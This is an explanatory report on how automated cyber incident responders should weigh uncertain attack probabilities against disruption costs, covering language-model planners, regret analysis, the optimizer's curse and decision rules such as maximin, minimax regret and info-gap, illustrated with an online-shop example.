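These savings depend on the simulation's measure of cost, which includes lost service, patches and repairs but not stolen data. An intruder copying customer records does more harm with every time step, so the same policy could be bad for the online shop. Patching was also the only form of containment in the simulation, and it took a component offline for two time steps. A firewall rule that confined the attacker without interrupting service would make containment look much better.

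### Plans from language models

All these methods require someone to list the possible states and actions in advance and estimate their probabilities. Two recent planners use a language model for most of this work. Both describe progress with six yes-or-no questions: whether the defender has contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, protected the system against a repeat and restored service. Recovery is complete when all six answers are yes.

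*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* describes a planner that uses a fairly small, 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. The planner also looks up current information about the threats named in the logs. At each step, the model proposes three possible actions. For each one, it predicts how the six answers would change, then keeps proposing further actions and predicting their effects until all six answers are yes. It does this three times per action, and the planner chooses the action with the shortest average path to recovery.

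The researchers tested it on recorded incidents from four public datasets, including some false alarms. They measured recovery time as the number of actions in the plan, counting any action with unnecessary steps twice.

| Planner | Average recovery time |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 13.46 |
| Without looking up threat information | 14.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 |
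| Without simulating actions forward | 20.87 |
| Without the further training | 25.68 |

The full method was 17% faster than the best of the three general models, but without the forward simulation it would have been slower than all three. About 3.0% of its recoveries failed, close to Gemini 2.5's 3.3%. Newer models have since replaced all three general models.

The forward simulation is meant to filter out "hallucinated" actions, which the paper defines as those that bring recovery no closer. If each of the three proposals independently had a 20% chance of being useless, all three would be useless only 0.8% of the time. In the tests, proposing more actions helped less than this kind of calculation predicts. The paper suggests that this is because three simulations per action were too few. Another likely reason is that the same model proposes and judges the actions, so a mistaken idea about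 the attack can affect both steps. The paper recommends that a person approve the actions in most cases.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) adds a way to correct such mistakes. Its planner, also built on a 14-billion-parameter model, treats the incident as a partially observable Markov decision process. It starts with a guess about the attacker's tactics, simulates three candidate actions and carries out the one with the lowest average cost. It also predicts which alerts should follow. If the real alerts are very different, a larger model, GPT-5.2, suggests other tactics, and the planner starts again from the new guess. This resembles updating a belief, except that the planner works from one guess at a time instead of assigning a probability to each possibility.

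Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster than with the same three families of general models. Checking predictions against real alerts helped less than the forward simulation or the further training, perhaps because most test incidents needed only about five actions. The planner also predicted alerts from normal activity much less accurately than those from most attacks, which is a weakness if the alarm might be false. It took about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan on one high-end processor, or roughly four minutes per action. At that speed, it could contain an intruder who moves at the 29-minute average CrowdStrike reports, but not the fastest intruders.

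### What recovery time leaves out

Neither planner minimises expected loss plus disruption. Gao and colleagues define the cost of an action as the minutes it takes, but in their tests an action costs 1, or 2 if it is superfluous, and a failed recovery costs 20. GPT-5.2 is the judge. Unplugging one server and shutting down the whole shop therefore score the same if both contain the attack. Gao and colleagues instruct the model to avoid unnecessary disruption, but the score doesn't measure it. Both papers call for better measures in future work.

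Counting actions also ignores their order. Suppose the shop has two recovery plans, each with six one-hour steps. An attacker does $20,000 of damage an hour until the containment step ends, and then the shop is offline and loses $2,900 in profit an hour until the plan is finished. One plan contains the attack in the first hour, so a real attack costs $20,000 in damage and $14,500 in lost profit. The other investigates for three hours and contains the attack in the fourth, so a real attack costs $80,000 in damage and $5,800 in lost profit. Both plans have a recovery time of six, but the second costs $51,300 more.

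If the alarm is false and the shop completes the plan anyway, early containment costs $8,700 more. It has the lower expected cost only when q is above 0.145, and neither planner's objective includes q.

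## How wrong estimates change the choice

An automated responder has only estimates of q, s, B and C, whether from logs, experts, field data or a language model, and some of them will be wrong. A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes the responder's choice. For example, the online shop isolates its server because it estimates the attack probability at 0.3. If the true probability is 0.27, isolating is worth less than the shop estimated but is still the best option, so the error does no harm.

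The table shows how far each estimate can be off before isolating stops being the best option, if the other estimates are right.

| Input | Shop's estimate | Isolating is best if the true value is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack probability (q) | 0.3 | above 0.242 |
| Success probability of isolating | 0.9 | above 0.783 |
| Success probability of blocking | 0.3 | below 0.417 |
| Preventable loss (B) | $200,000 | $161,000 to $1.85 million |
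| Disruption cost of isolating | $30,000 | below $37,000 |

When the true value lies on the other side of a threshold from the estimate, the regret is the difference in net benefit between the best option and the one chosen. The regret from isolating the server instead of blocking the address is $200 if the true q is 0.24, just below the threshold, and $5,000 if it is 0.2. If the true q is 0.1, blocking gains $5,000 while isolating loses $12,000, so the regret is $17,000.

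Underestimating q can cost more than overestimating it. If the shop estimates q at 0.2 and blocks the address, it gives up $7,000 when the true q is 0.3 and $79,000 when it is 0.9. If it isolates the server when blocking would have been better, it loses at most the $30,000 disruption cost.

An alarm is either real or false, so its "true" q is the share of alarms with the same evidence that turn out to be real. Regret compares the shop's choice with that of someone who knew this share but not whether this particular alarm was real. If the true q is 0.3, isolating the server over a false alarm from a backup job wastes $30,000, but the regret is zero.

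### What a noisy estimate costs

Doctors face a similar problem when they use a predicted-risk threshold to decide whom to treat. One American guideline suggests considering preventive drugs when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. Dominitz and Manski (2025) study such rules in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*. Expected regret is the probability of making the wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss.

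For two options, this gives a simple formula. Let D be the true gap in net benefit between them. The responder's estimate of the gap is right on average, but has a normal (bell-shaped) error with standard deviation σ. It picks the worse option when the error is larger than D and in the wrong direction, so

expected regret = D × Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With σ at $10,000, the results are as follows.

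| True gap (D) | Chance of the wrong choice | Expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 46% | $460 |
| $3,000 | 38% | $1,150 |
| $7,500 | 23% | $1,700 |
| $15,000 | 7% | $1,000 |
| $30,000 | 0.1% | $40 |

A responder choosing between nearly equal options is often wrong but loses little. As the gap D between the options grows, mistakes lose more utility but become rare. Expected regret is highest when D is about 0.75σ, and even there it is only about 0.17σ.

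This limits how much a better estimate can be worth. The gap between isolating and blocking changes by $1,200 for each percentage point of q. If the shop's estimate of q has a standard deviation of 0.1, σ is $12,000 and expected regret is at most about $2,040 per alarm, so removing all of that noise can't be worth more than that. Opocher (2026) reviews research that uses worst-case regret to compare ways of collecting data in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, and interprets this regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay to compensate people for wrong decisions.

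Requiring strong proof before acting can make regret much larger. Suppose the shop isolates the server only if its estimate of the gap passes a standard significance test, meaning the estimate exceeds 1.645σ. With D at $7,000 and σ at $10,000, the shop wrongly chooses blocking 83% of the time, and its expected regret is $5,800. If it chose the option with the higher estimate, it would be wrong 24% of the time, with an expected regret of $1,700. The test controls how often the shop isolates without good reason but doesn't account for what it loses by not isolating. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) makes the same criticism of medical trials. Over a wide range of sample sizes, choosing the treatment with the better average result always came much closer to the best possible outcome than common significance tests did.

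### Errors that multiply

The expected loss prevented is the product q × s × B, so errors in the three estimates multiply. The product is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 times its true value if all three estimates are 20% too high, and about half its true value if all three are 20% too low.

By the shop's estimates, isolating prevents $36,000 more expected loss than blocking and costs $29,000 more. If only one of q, B, or the set of success probabilities is 20% too high, the true difference in loss prevented is $30,000, and isolating is still $1,000 better. If any two are 20% too high, the difference falls to $25,000, and isolating is $4,000 worse than blocking. If all three are, isolating is about $8,200 worse. The shop could therefore make the wrong choice if it tested each estimate only separately, because no single error of this size changes which option is better.

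Independent errors partly cancel, so if each estimate has a standard deviation of 20% of its true value, the product has a standard deviation of about 35%. But errors often have a common cause. An analyst who has just read about a serious break-in may overestimate the chance of an attack, the damage it would do and the need for a strong response. An error in C matters less because C is added separately, so a 20% error in the cost of isolating changes the net benefit by $6,000, whatever the other errors are.

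### Why bias is worse than noise

Noise raises an estimate on some alarms and lowers it on others, while bias shifts it in the same direction every time. If isolation is truly worth $7,000 more than blocking, noise with a standard deviation of $10,000 in the shop's estimate of that advantage costs it about $1,700 per alarm on average. If the shop instead underestimates the advantage by $10,000 every time, it always chooses blocking and loses $7,000 per alarm.

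Averaging more estimates also reduces noise, but it does not reduce any bias they share. With four independent estimates, the standard deviation halves to $5,000 and the expected regret falls to about $570.

Overestimating q does no harm for a particular alarm if isolating is already the best option. But a responder deals with many alarms, and a bias that is harmless when the true q is 0.3 may cause a needless isolation when it is 0.2.

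A model that is too simple can be biased however much data it learns from. Suppose half of the shop's alarms come from its web server, where 40% are real, and half come from a test machine, where 10% are real, with all other figures the same for both. A model that ignores the source gives every alarm a q of 0.25. More data won't change that estimate, because it is perfectly calibrated for the alarms as a whole. But it leads the shop to isolate both machines. Isolation is the right choice for the web server but loses $17,000 on each alarm from the test machine, so the average regret across all alarms is $8,500.

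Dominitz and Manski calculated the largest possible regret for several models that were too simple in this way. If the true risks could follow any pattern, regret stayed far above zero even with unlimited data. If the risks could only rise or stay level from one group to the next, these models often did almost as well as the correct one, as long as the threshold suited the model. The textbook threshold may therefore be wrong for a biased detector. If a detector always reports q 0.1 too low, the shop should isolate at a reported 0.142 instead of 0.242.

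They also found that noise sometimes reduces regret. If the true q is 0.3 and a biased detector always reports 0.2, the shop always blocks and loses $7,000 per alarm. If the reports instead vary around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about a third are above 0.242. The shop isolates on those alarms, and its average regret falls to about $4,600. Correcting the bias would be better than adding noise, but a more consistent detector doesn't always lead to better decisions.

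### How wrong the base rate can be

Some choices stay the same over a very wide range of estimates. If a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, as Ulvila and Gaffney assumed, responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of an intrusion is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. Their detector resembled one from the 1998 DARPA test and had five settings. The least sensitive setting caught 60% of intrusions and raised false alarms on 2 in every 100,000 harmless sessions, while the most sensitive caught 72% and raised false alarms on 15 in every 100,000.

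This threshold explains why answering alarms is the best policy only for base rates from 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 7.1 × 10⁻³. Below that range, the chance of an intrusion is under 0.2% even after an alarm at the most cautious setting, and above it, the chance is over 0.2% even when the detector stays silent.

In one day of the DARPA test, there were 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, a base rate of 6.52 × 10⁻⁵. Answering alarms would still have been right if the true rate had been 100 times higher or more than 900 times lower. A smaller error in the base rate can change which setting is best. The sensitive setting is best at the test's base rate, but the cautious one is best when fewer than one session in a million is an intrusion. The day's costs, counted in false alarms, work out as follows.

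| Policy | Intrusions missed | False alarms answered | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer alarms at the sensitive setting | 12 | 99 | 6,100 |
| Answer alarms at the cautious setting | 17 | 13 | 8,600 |
| Ignore all alarms | 43 | 0 | 21,500 |
| Treat every session as an intrusion | 0 | 660,000 | 660,000 |

A defender who greatly underestimated how often intrusions occur, and so chose the cautious setting, would incur costs about 40% higher than necessary. Ignoring the alarms would cost three and a half times as much as the best policy.

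At the sensitive setting, only about 24% of alarms are real, but that is more than 100 times the 0.2% threshold. Staff who saw three false alarms for every real one might wrongly conclude that the detector was useless. This result depends on responses costing much less than missed intrusions, and on Ulvila and Gaffney's assumption that every response works. For the online shop, a q of 0.24 is almost exactly at the threshold between blocking and isolating, so choosing the wrong one would cost only about $200.

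Adding a second, independent detector of the same quality cuts the expected cost at the test's base rate by more than two-thirds. It also widens the range of base rates over which alarms are worth answering. But the base rate now also determines how many alarms should trigger a response: both detectors' alarms if fewer than about 2.5 sessions in a million are intrusions, and just one if intrusions are more common. The improvement would be smaller if the detectors tended to miss the same attacks.

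The detector's error rates may be wrong too. In *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) built a simple detector that raised an alarm when a program started with unusually long input, a sign of one common attack type. They tuned it on two weeks of the DARPA data, which contained 81,108 program launches and 13 attacks, and set the cost of a missed attack at 850 and of a false alarm at 100. A length limit of 399 caught every attack, at an expected cost of 0.028 per launch. They chose it over a limit of 773, which raised no false alarms but caught only ten attacks and, from their figures, would have had an expected cost of 0.031.

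On three other weeks of data, the limit of 399 cost 0.069 per launch, more than twice what Cárdenas and colleagues had expected, even though attacks were less common. Ordinary programs sometimes started with long input, and more attacks got past the detector. They then retuned the detector, this time allowing for some missed attacks and extra false alarms, and chose a limit of 773, which cost only 0.027 in the same three weeks. The original choice had rested on little evidence, since the higher limit would have looked better from the start if it had caught one more of the 13 attacks.

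### The optimizer's curse

The option that looks best in a test often does worse in use than the test suggested. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. The option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that was overestimated, so on average its true value is lower than its estimate.

The highest estimate tends to overstate an option's value by more as the number of options grows. If all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85σ with three options, 1.54σ with ten and about 2σ with thirty. If ten mitigations each have a true net benefit of $10,000 and σ is $5,000, the highest estimate will average about $17,700.

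Auctions have the same problem, because the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes inflated estimates from bad choices in randomised experiments. If the ten mitigations are equally good, choosing any of them causes no regret, however much the responder overrates it. Overestimation and regret also change differently as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives corrected figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, because the original figures understated the disappointment.

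| Spacing between true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85σ | 33% |
| 1σ | 0.54σ | 73% |
| 2σ | 0.21σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 0.07σ | 98% |

The inflated estimate does affect the choice when one option, such as doing nothing, has a known value. Suppose ten mitigations would each lose the shop $5,000 on a certain kind of alarm, and σ is again $5,000. A responder that considered only one of them would wrongly act on 16% of these alarms. With all ten available, at least one appears worthwhile 82% of the time, and the average regret rises from about $800 to $4,100. A longer list of mitigations can therefore make a responder act too often, even if each estimate is unbiased.

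This calculation assumes independent errors. An error in q or B affects all the mitigations, so it does little to favour one over another. The curse here comes mainly from separate errors in each mitigation's s and C.

The curse can also distort a responder's record of the benefit it has produced. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a long series of choices between two options. Picking the option with the higher estimate can be the right policy each time, but adding up the chosen estimates overstates the total benefit. If the two options are equally good and σ is $5,000, the average overestimate is about $2,800, or $2.8 million over 1,000 alarms. A security team should use measured outcomes to calculate what its responder has saved.

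### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the responder would expect before seeing that estimate. If both the prior and the error are normal, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true values around the prior mean. A precise estimate has w close to 1 and changes little, while a noisy one moves most of the way to the prior mean.

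Suppose the shop's experience suggests that mitigations have an average net benefit of $10,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. It estimates isolation at $24,000, with an error of $5,000, and a new, barely tested tool at $32,000, with an error of $20,000. The adjusted figures are $21,200 for isolation and $14,400 for the new tool, so the shop should isolate the server.

If all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, shrinking them keeps their order but can change whether the best one looks better than doing nothing. Suppose the shop's prior for the ten mitigations that each lose $5,000 has a mean of −$5,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000. An estimate must then be above $5,000 to stay positive after shrinking. The responder acts on 21% of these alarms instead of 82%, and its average regret falls to about $1,000.

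Success probabilities need the same treatment. If ten new mitigations each stop 60% of attacks and the shop tries each one in three real attacks, there is a 91% chance that at least one will stop all three. If the shop takes that record literally, it will set s to 1. If it instead starts with an estimate of 0.6 and gives it the weight of ten past attacks, the new estimate is (6 + 3) / (10 + 3) = 0.69. At q = 0.3, this reduces the overestimate of expected loss prevented from $24,000 to about $5,500.

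A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, compares precise and noisy estimates using boxes of gold coins. One box has a precise label of 50 coins. Nine others contain 45 coins each, but their labels have random errors of up to 20 coins. The highest of the nine labels was 60, so anyone who trusted it would have got 45 coins instead of 50.

Other readers of the essay asked where the prior should come from. This is the method's main weakness, because a bad prior replaces noise with bias. If the shop shrinks its $24,000 estimate for isolation halfway toward a prior mean of zero, the estimate falls to $12,000. If the shop knows the value of blocking precisely, the estimate for blocking stays near $17,000, so the shop blocks the address and gives up $7,000 if the original estimates were right. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026)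 reports that shrinking removed the average overestimate of the selected results in 10,000 simulated experiments, but the simulation used the correct prior. Responders should base their prior on similar past cases and check it against outcomes.

### Noisy attack probabilities in a simulated power system

Noise in the estimates may matter little if the same defence is best under most plausible estimates. In *BASCPS*, Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020) simulated two defenders protecting a solar generator and an electric-vehicle charging station. An attacker had to complete a series of steps to reach either one. Each defender divided a fixed budget among the steps, and spending more on a step made the attacker less likely to complete it.

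Some of the simulated defenders judged probabilities correctly. Others treated small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, a bias that psychologists have found in many people. At one of the stronger levels of bias in the study, a probability of 0.01 feels like 0.08 and one of 0.9 feels like 0.77. If a person with this bias set the online shop's estimates, a true q of 0.2 would become 0.26. The shop would then isolate the server when it should block the address, with a regret of $5,000.

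Abdallah and colleagues based the probability of each step on published ratings of real software flaws. They then added normally distributed errors with standard deviations of up to 0.3, keeping every probability between 0 and 1. The errors changed the total loss much less for the unbiased defenders than for those with a moderate or strong bias. The unbiased defenders had put most of their money into steps that the attacker could not avoid, and protecting those steps helps no matter which route is easiest. The biased defenders had spread their money over alternative routes, where the value of protection depends more on the probabilities. The researchers found the same pattern in a simulated industrial control system.

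In both systems, the defenders spent their budgets before any attack, so the simulation did not test responses to uncertain alarms. The errors were also centred on the original probabilities, except for the effect of keeping them between 0 and 1. If the published ratings made every attack step look harder than it was, the simulation would not show this.

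## Rules for unreliable probabilities and for attackers who adapt

Sometimes a defender can't say how likely an attack is or how far off an estimate might be. Suppose the online shop's alarm comes from a new detector with no track record, and the analysts will say only that q lies between 0.05 and 0.5. That range includes 0.242, the threshold between blocking the address and isolating the server, so the defender can't use the net-benefit rule to choose an action until somebody supplies a single figure for q.

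It still rules out two options, because at every q in the range, doing nothing is worse than blocking, and shutting the shop is worse than isolating. To choose between blocking and isolating, the shop needs another rule. The table gives the figures that the main candidate rules use. Regret is measured against the best option at the same q, and the last column adds the average loss from the attack to the cost of disruption.

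| Option | Net benefit at q = 0.05 | Net benefit at q = 0.5 | Largest regret | Largest average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Block one address | +$2,000 | +$29,000 | $31,000 | $71,000 |
| Isolate the server | −$21,000 | +$60,000 | $23,000 | $40,000 |
| Shut the shop | −$70,100 | +$19,000 | $72,100 | $81,000 |

### Maximin expected utility

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with an experiment proposed by Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People who can win $100 by drawing a ball of a given colour often prefer to draw from the first urn, whether that colour is black or red. No single probability explains this, because they would have to think that black and red each have less than an even chance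 in the second urn.

The explanation that Gilboa and Schmeidler adopt is that people consider a whole set of probabilities possible and judge each bet by the worst of them. The value of an option is then

value = the minimum, over every probability in the set, of the option's expected utility

and the person chooses the option with the highest value. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms behaves as if following this rule. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, holds that if two options are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either. With the second urn, a coin toss between black and red gives exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

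If the shop applies maximin to net benefit, it blocks the address. The worst case for blocking is a gain of $2,000, while the worst case for isolating is a loss of $21,000.

The usual objection is that maximin is too pessimistic. The shop would still block if the top of the range were 1 instead of 0.5, although isolating is worth $91,000 more than blocking when an attack is certain. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage gives the example of a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. He loses 1 unit if he replaces it, loses 10 if he uses it and falls, and gains 1 if he uses it and it is sound. If he considers only the worst outcome, he throws the ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound.

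Savage was criticising a version of the rule that uses no probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version can respond to evidence, because evidence can change the set of probabilities. If the logs narrowed the shop's range to between 0.3 and 0.5, maximin would favour isolating, with a worst case of $24,000 against $17,000 for blocking. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* further defends the rule by separating two standards. Choosing one option over another is "objectively rational" if the chosen option has at least as high an expected utility under every probability in the set. Where the ranking depends on which probability is used, choosing the option with the higher minimum expected utility is "subjectively rational". On this account, the shop has objective grounds for preferring blocking to doing nothing, but its preference for blocking over isolating depends on its attitude to uncertainty.

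The shop must also decide whether to apply maximin to net benefit or to total loss. Net benefit compares each option with doing nothing, which costs more when q is high. Gilboa and Schmeidler define their rule over final outcomes. If the shop does the same and counts the total loss from the attack and the disruption, the worst case is $40,000 for isolating and $71,000 for blocking, so maximin now favours isolating. In effect, applying maximin to net benefit guards against needless disruption, while applying it to total loss guards against the attack. The choice of measure doesn't matter under expected value, because for any single q both measures rank the options identically.

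### Minimax regret

Savage himself proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, though he called regret "loss". For the shop, this means isolating the server. The largest regret from isolating is $23,000, if q is 0.05 and blocking would have been better, while the largest regret from blocking is $31,000, if q is 0.5. Two cautious rules therefore disagree when the shop uses net benefit. The regret figures are the same whether the shop uses net benefit or total loss, because any loss that the choice can't affect cancels out.

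With only two serious contenders, the rule favours whichever is better at the midpoint of the range, here 0.275. A small change in the range can therefore reverse the choice. If the analysts set the top of the range at 0.4, the midpoint falls to 0.225 and the shop blocks.

Savage also allowed the decision-maker to choose at random. If the shop isolated the server with 57% probability and otherwise blocked, its largest regret would be only about $13,200. He admitted that such advice can be absurd. His example was an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Minimax regret recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone would have thought the engines likely to survive.

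Another objection, from Herman Chernoff, is that an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose the range is 0.05 to 0.4, so the shop blocks. Someone then suggests isolating the server and resetting every staff password, which would work 99% of the time and cost $32,000. The largest regret of this new option is $24,100. Adding it also raises the largest regret of blocking from $19,000 to $24,200, because it improves the best result available at q = 0.4. The largest regret of isolating alone stays at $23,000, which is now the lowest. The shop therefore switches to isolating the server without resetting the passwords, although nothing about blocking or isolating has changed.

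Savage replied that this objection would be devastating if the rule were meant to find the best option, but it is only a rule of thumb for people who can't settle on a probability. He thought the rule most acceptable when the largest regret is small. If cheap evidence let the shop narrow q to between 0.2 and 0.3, the largest regret from isolating would be only $5,000.

Savage found a more natural use for the rule in committees. Suppose the shop's head of security thinks q is 0.5 and its sales manager thinks it is 0.05. The sales manager would see isolating as a $23,000 mistake, and the head of security would see blocking as a $31,000 mistake, so isolating is the compromise with the smaller grievance. Savage noted that this is undemocratic, since ten people who agree with the sales manager would count no more than one. By the 1972 edition he had lost faith in minimax rules as a foundation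 for statistics and listed them among its "ill-founded" devices.

### Info-gap analysis

Maximin and minimax regret both need a range of possible values, whereas info-gap analysis is meant for a defender who has an estimate but doesn't know how wrong it might be. Yakov Ben-Haim developed it from work on mechanical reliability, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. The defender first sets a requirement that the outcome must meet, then works out how wrong the estimate could be before each option fails to meet it. The most robust option is the one that tolerates the largest error.

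Suppose the shop estimates q at 0.3. The answer depends on what it requires.

| Required net benefit | Error in q that blocking tolerates | Error in q that isolating tolerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 0.283 | 0.133 |
| $10,000 | 0.117 | 0.078 |
| $15,000 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| $20,000 | Cannot meet it | 0.022 |

A shop that only wants to avoid losing money should block, and one that needs a net benefit of at least $15,000 should isolate. The better choice changes when the required net benefit is $13,500, which both options yield when q is 0.242. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls this "preference reversal" and considers it a strength, because the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs.

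He also argues that the more robust option is often the one more likely to meet the requirement, even though the method uses no probabilities. This holds for the shop, because isolating yields $15,000 whenever q is at least 0.25, while blocking does so only when q is at least 0.267. Isolating therefore succeeds whenever blocking does. The argument is weaker when s, B and C are also uncertain, because each option may then succeed where the other fails.

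The main critic of info-gap decision theory, Moshe Sniedovich, argues in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) that it is incautious to measure robustness to severe uncertainty by a "radius of stability", the distance from an estimate at which things first go wrong. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* argues that the method is a simple case of maximin and examines only values near the estimate. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) adds that vast regions of possibility may have no effect on the result. For instance, when the shop requires $15,000, the analysis favours isolating regardless of what happens at q = 0.05, where isolating loses $21,000.

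Ben-Haim replies that the two methods measure different things. Maximin measures how bad the worst case is, which requires a believable worst case, while info-gap measures how much error a decision can tolerate. If it can tolerate very little, the defender should trust the decision only if the true value is close to the estimate. This reply is fair as long as somebody checks the size of the tolerance. An automated responder that always took the most robust option would isolate the server even though that choice tolerates an error of only 0.05, which is little reassurance when the detector has no track record.

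### Comparing whole loss distributions

The rules so far reduce each option to a number. In *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory*, Rass, König and Schauer (2022) instead compare the full range of possible losses. They study skilled intruders who stay hidden for long periods, about whom a defender may have only experts' ratings such as "low" and "high". These ratings may conflict for good reasons, since a patch is highly effective if it closes the hole the attacker means to use but nearly useless if the attacker has already installed another way in. An average rating of "medium" would be wrong in both cases.

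Their method keeps all the ratings and compares options starting with the worst category. It prefers the option with the smaller chance of a loss in that category, and moves to the next category only if the chances are equal. For losses measured on a continuous scale, it raises each possible loss to a power, takes the average, and prefers the option whose average is lower for all sufficiently high powers. High powers magnify large losses, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the largest possible losses.

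This method puts unlimited weight on the worst category. Suppose the shop classes every loss above $150,000 as severe. Shutting down leaves the smallest chance of a severe loss, so at q = 0.3 the method selects it despite its net benefit of −$20,600. It would do so even if that chance were only one in a million lower than with isolating.

Using exact dollar amounts instead of categories reverses the ranking. The largest possible loss is $280,000 if a shutdown fails, $230,000 if isolation fails, $201,000 if blocking fails and $200,000 if the shop does nothing. Doing nothing ranks first because a failed mitigation always adds its own cost to the damage. The choice of category boundaries can therefore affect the ranking more than the evidence does. Rass and colleagues intend the emphasis on extremes, since they expect an organisation to absorb small losses anyway. Their ordering therefore suits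 a threat to the company's survival better than a routine alarm.

In *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences*, Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth (2021) disproved earlier claims that the tail order can rank any two smooth loss distributions on a bounded range. They constructed pairs of distributions whose moments keep overtaking each other as the power rises, so neither ranks above the other. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (2021) repeats one of their counterexamples, and the corrected paper by Rass and colleagues restricts the method to a narrower class of distributions. A defender who uses a few rating categories can still always rank the options.

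### Precision gates

Commercial products often deal with unreliable probabilities by acting only on very strong evidence. Microsoft says its Defender security software automatically isolates a device only after a high-confidence verdict, with a threshold "maintained at 99% precision", meaning that 99% of positive verdicts are correct.

Isolating a device only when q is at least 0.99 fits the net-benefit rule only if C is 99% of s × B. A needless isolation would then do 99 times as much harm as a justified one does good. For the shop's server, the disruption cost would have to be $178,200 instead of $30,000. Ulvila and Gaffney's threshold of about 0.2% is at the opposite extreme.

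But precision is an average over all isolated devices, while a threshold limits how uncertain any one of them can be. Suppose Defender isolates 1,000 devices, of which 980 are certainly compromised and 20 have a q of 0.5. About 990 of the isolations are correct, so precision is 99%, even though the software isolated 20 devices at even odds. If the number of obvious cases doubled, it could isolate 40 doubtful devices and precision would still be 99%. A product could therefore become less cautious about doubtful cases without any change in its published precision.

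A defender should set the threshold based on its costs and accept whatever precision results, even if many isolations are needless. Precision also does not count missed attacks. Software that isolated only one in ten compromised devices, and almost never a healthy one, would pass a 99% precision test.

A strict gate makes more sense for a vendor than for a single customer. Microsoft has to set a policy for many organisations whose losses and disruption costs it doesn't know, and a mistake in its software could affect many of them at once. A strict gate probably prevents some isolations that individual customers would have wanted.

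Microsoft limits the disruption in other ways. Automatic isolation applies only to workstations and ends after a set time, and operators can release a device earlier. The device keeps its connection to the security service, and customers can exempt other services. These limits lower C and so justify acting on weaker evidence. But if the time limit expires before anyone has cleaned the machine, the isolation may only have delayed the attack.

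Microsoft describes an attack on the direct-selling company QNET in which the attacker used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch malicious code. Two detection engines raised alerts in the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the machine and another 26 to do so, and Microsoft reports no further malicious activity. The case shows that Defender can act within about two minutes, but one success chosen by the vendor can't show how often it isolates the wrong machine.

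### Low-regret automation and referral to a person

Another approach is to decide in advance which kinds of action software may take on its own. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) sorts actions by benefit and "regret", here meaning harm to normal operations rather than Savage's measure.

| Benefit | Regret | Example | Advice |
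| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | Removing known malware | Automate, as most organisations already do |
| Low | Low | Blocking a suspect address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted | Best place to add automation |
| High | High | Dealing with a compromised website that the business depends on | Automate only with oversight |
| Low | High | A disruptive response to an unconfirmed threat | Investigate further |

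The guide counts unconfirmed threats as low-benefit, so its "benefit" roughly corresponds to q × s × B and its "regret" to C. Its advice on low-benefit, low-regret actions follows from the net-benefit rule, because a mitigation that causes almost no disruption is worth using even on weak evidence. The guide also notes that many organisations insist on approving their own automated responses, yet let antivirus vendors take the same actions without knowing how the software chooses them.

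Two levels of regret are too coarse when alarms are frequent. Blocking an address is the shop's mildest mitigation, but it costs $1,000 and, on an alarm with a q of 0.01, prevents only $600 of expected loss. Over 1,000 such alarms, the shop would lose a net $400,000 on an action that looks harmless each time. The guide's example avoids this problem because blocking an address that nobody uses costs almost nothing.

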